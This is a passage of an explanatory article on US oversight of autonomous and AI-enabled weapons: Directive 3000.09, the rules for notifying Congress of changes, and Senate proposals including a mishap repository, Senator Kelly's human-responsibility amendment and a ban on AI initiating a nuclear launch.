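In the letter's scenario, a hastily fielded weapon kills allied soldiers or local civilians, and the host government responds by restricting American forces. The political damage is large enough to give an adversary a reason to cause such an incident deliberately. The 2023 directive doesn't require reviewers to consider whether deploying a weapon would tempt an adversary to do this.

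The 2023 directive may not cover decision-support software. If the department answered the questions about this software by adding rules to the directive, it would apply to some of the programs that advise commanders during a standoff.

Gallego's questions concern allies, host countries and American troops. He did not use the word "escalation" or ask how a rival would react to a weapon that hit its intended target. Briefings for allies could still help in a crisis. A rival across the border would not receive them, but an allied government that knows which American drones are crossing its territory is less likely to mistake one for an attack.

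A letter from one senator doesn't oblige the department to answer or to change anything. Congress has stronger tools, which are laws and money.

### What Congress has to be told

The annual defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the change and give the reasons for it. Later acts added requirements for a yearly report on approved weapons and a 30-day notice of any waiver.

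The committees therefore learn about a new directive after it takes effect. If Hegseth signed an update on 1 March abolishing the senior review required before fielding, a service could field a weapon without that review on 2 March, and the committees might not hear of the change until 31 March. They could then hold hearings, withhold money or write a new law, but could not have blocked the update. The same act entitles the committees to know about any update the department may have already issued but not published.

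The notice also has to explain only what the department changed, so officials would not have to say why if an update again left out escalation.

### The Senate's proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it approved in June 2026, as Liang reported. The bill would write the senior review into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban AI from initiating a nuclear launch. These provisions won't be binding unless the full Senate and the House agree on a single bill and the president signs it, and negotiators often drop or soften provisions before then.

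Separate proposals include Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act and a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Such bills have to pass both chambers on their own unless their sponsors can attach them to a larger bill. Sponsors usually choose the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

At present a deputy secretary can abolish the senior review, and a president can order its abolition. If a statute required the review, either would have to persuade Congress first, regardless of any yearly updates to the directive. Errors and gaps would also become harder to correct. The 2012 directive named an under secretary whose office the department split in 2018, and officials could fix that themselves by reissuing the text. The review's present criteria don't mention escalation. If Congress copied them into law, the department could still ask about escalation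 as an extra step, but a weapon's sponsors could argue that Congress had considered what reviewers should check and had chosen not to include it.

Senator Mark Kelly added his own provision to the bill, to keep people in authority over the lethal use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, connect it with the growing military use of AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Responsibility is different from control of each shot. A commander can be responsible for everything the matching patrol boat does and still have no time to stop it. The provision would not give the operators on shore more than 30 seconds, but it would make it clearer whom to blame for a clash, and a commander who expects blame may choose more cautious settings.

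The repository may be the most useful of the proposals for learning how these weapons behave. Each program now monitors its own weapons after fielding. A shared record would let the engineers of a Navy gun learn from a fault in an Army drone. It would also make mishap rates easier to estimate, because near misses are more common than disasters. If mishaps happen independently, the typical relative error in an estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number observed, which is 100 percent after one accidental shootdown and about 20 percent after 25 near misses. Engineers could then see within months whether a software update had helped, without waiting for fatal accidents.

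This works only if crews report honestly, and crews who fear punishment will report less. It also depends on what counts as a near miss. The case was obvious when the Gettysburg narrowly missed an American jet. It would be less obvious if two rival patrol boats aimed their radars at each other and then one lost contact and turned away, with no malfunction and no shots fired. That encounter would appear in a repository of close calls between armed forces, but not in one limited to technical faults. Commanders could learn a great deal from fifty such entries about where a war might start. Congress could include these encounters by defining a near miss to cover any automated exchange that an operator could not have stopped in time.

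The ban on AI initiating a nuclear launch is the provision that deals most directly with catastrophic escalation. It would give a president's promise the force of law, so a later administration could not withdraw it by memorandum. However, it covers only the last step, the launch itself. In the example of the two headquarters whose software recommends higher and higher readiness, an admiral approves every order, so the ban would never apply. It would also bind only the United States, so a rival that feared losing its missiles to fast American drones could still automate its own launch procedure.
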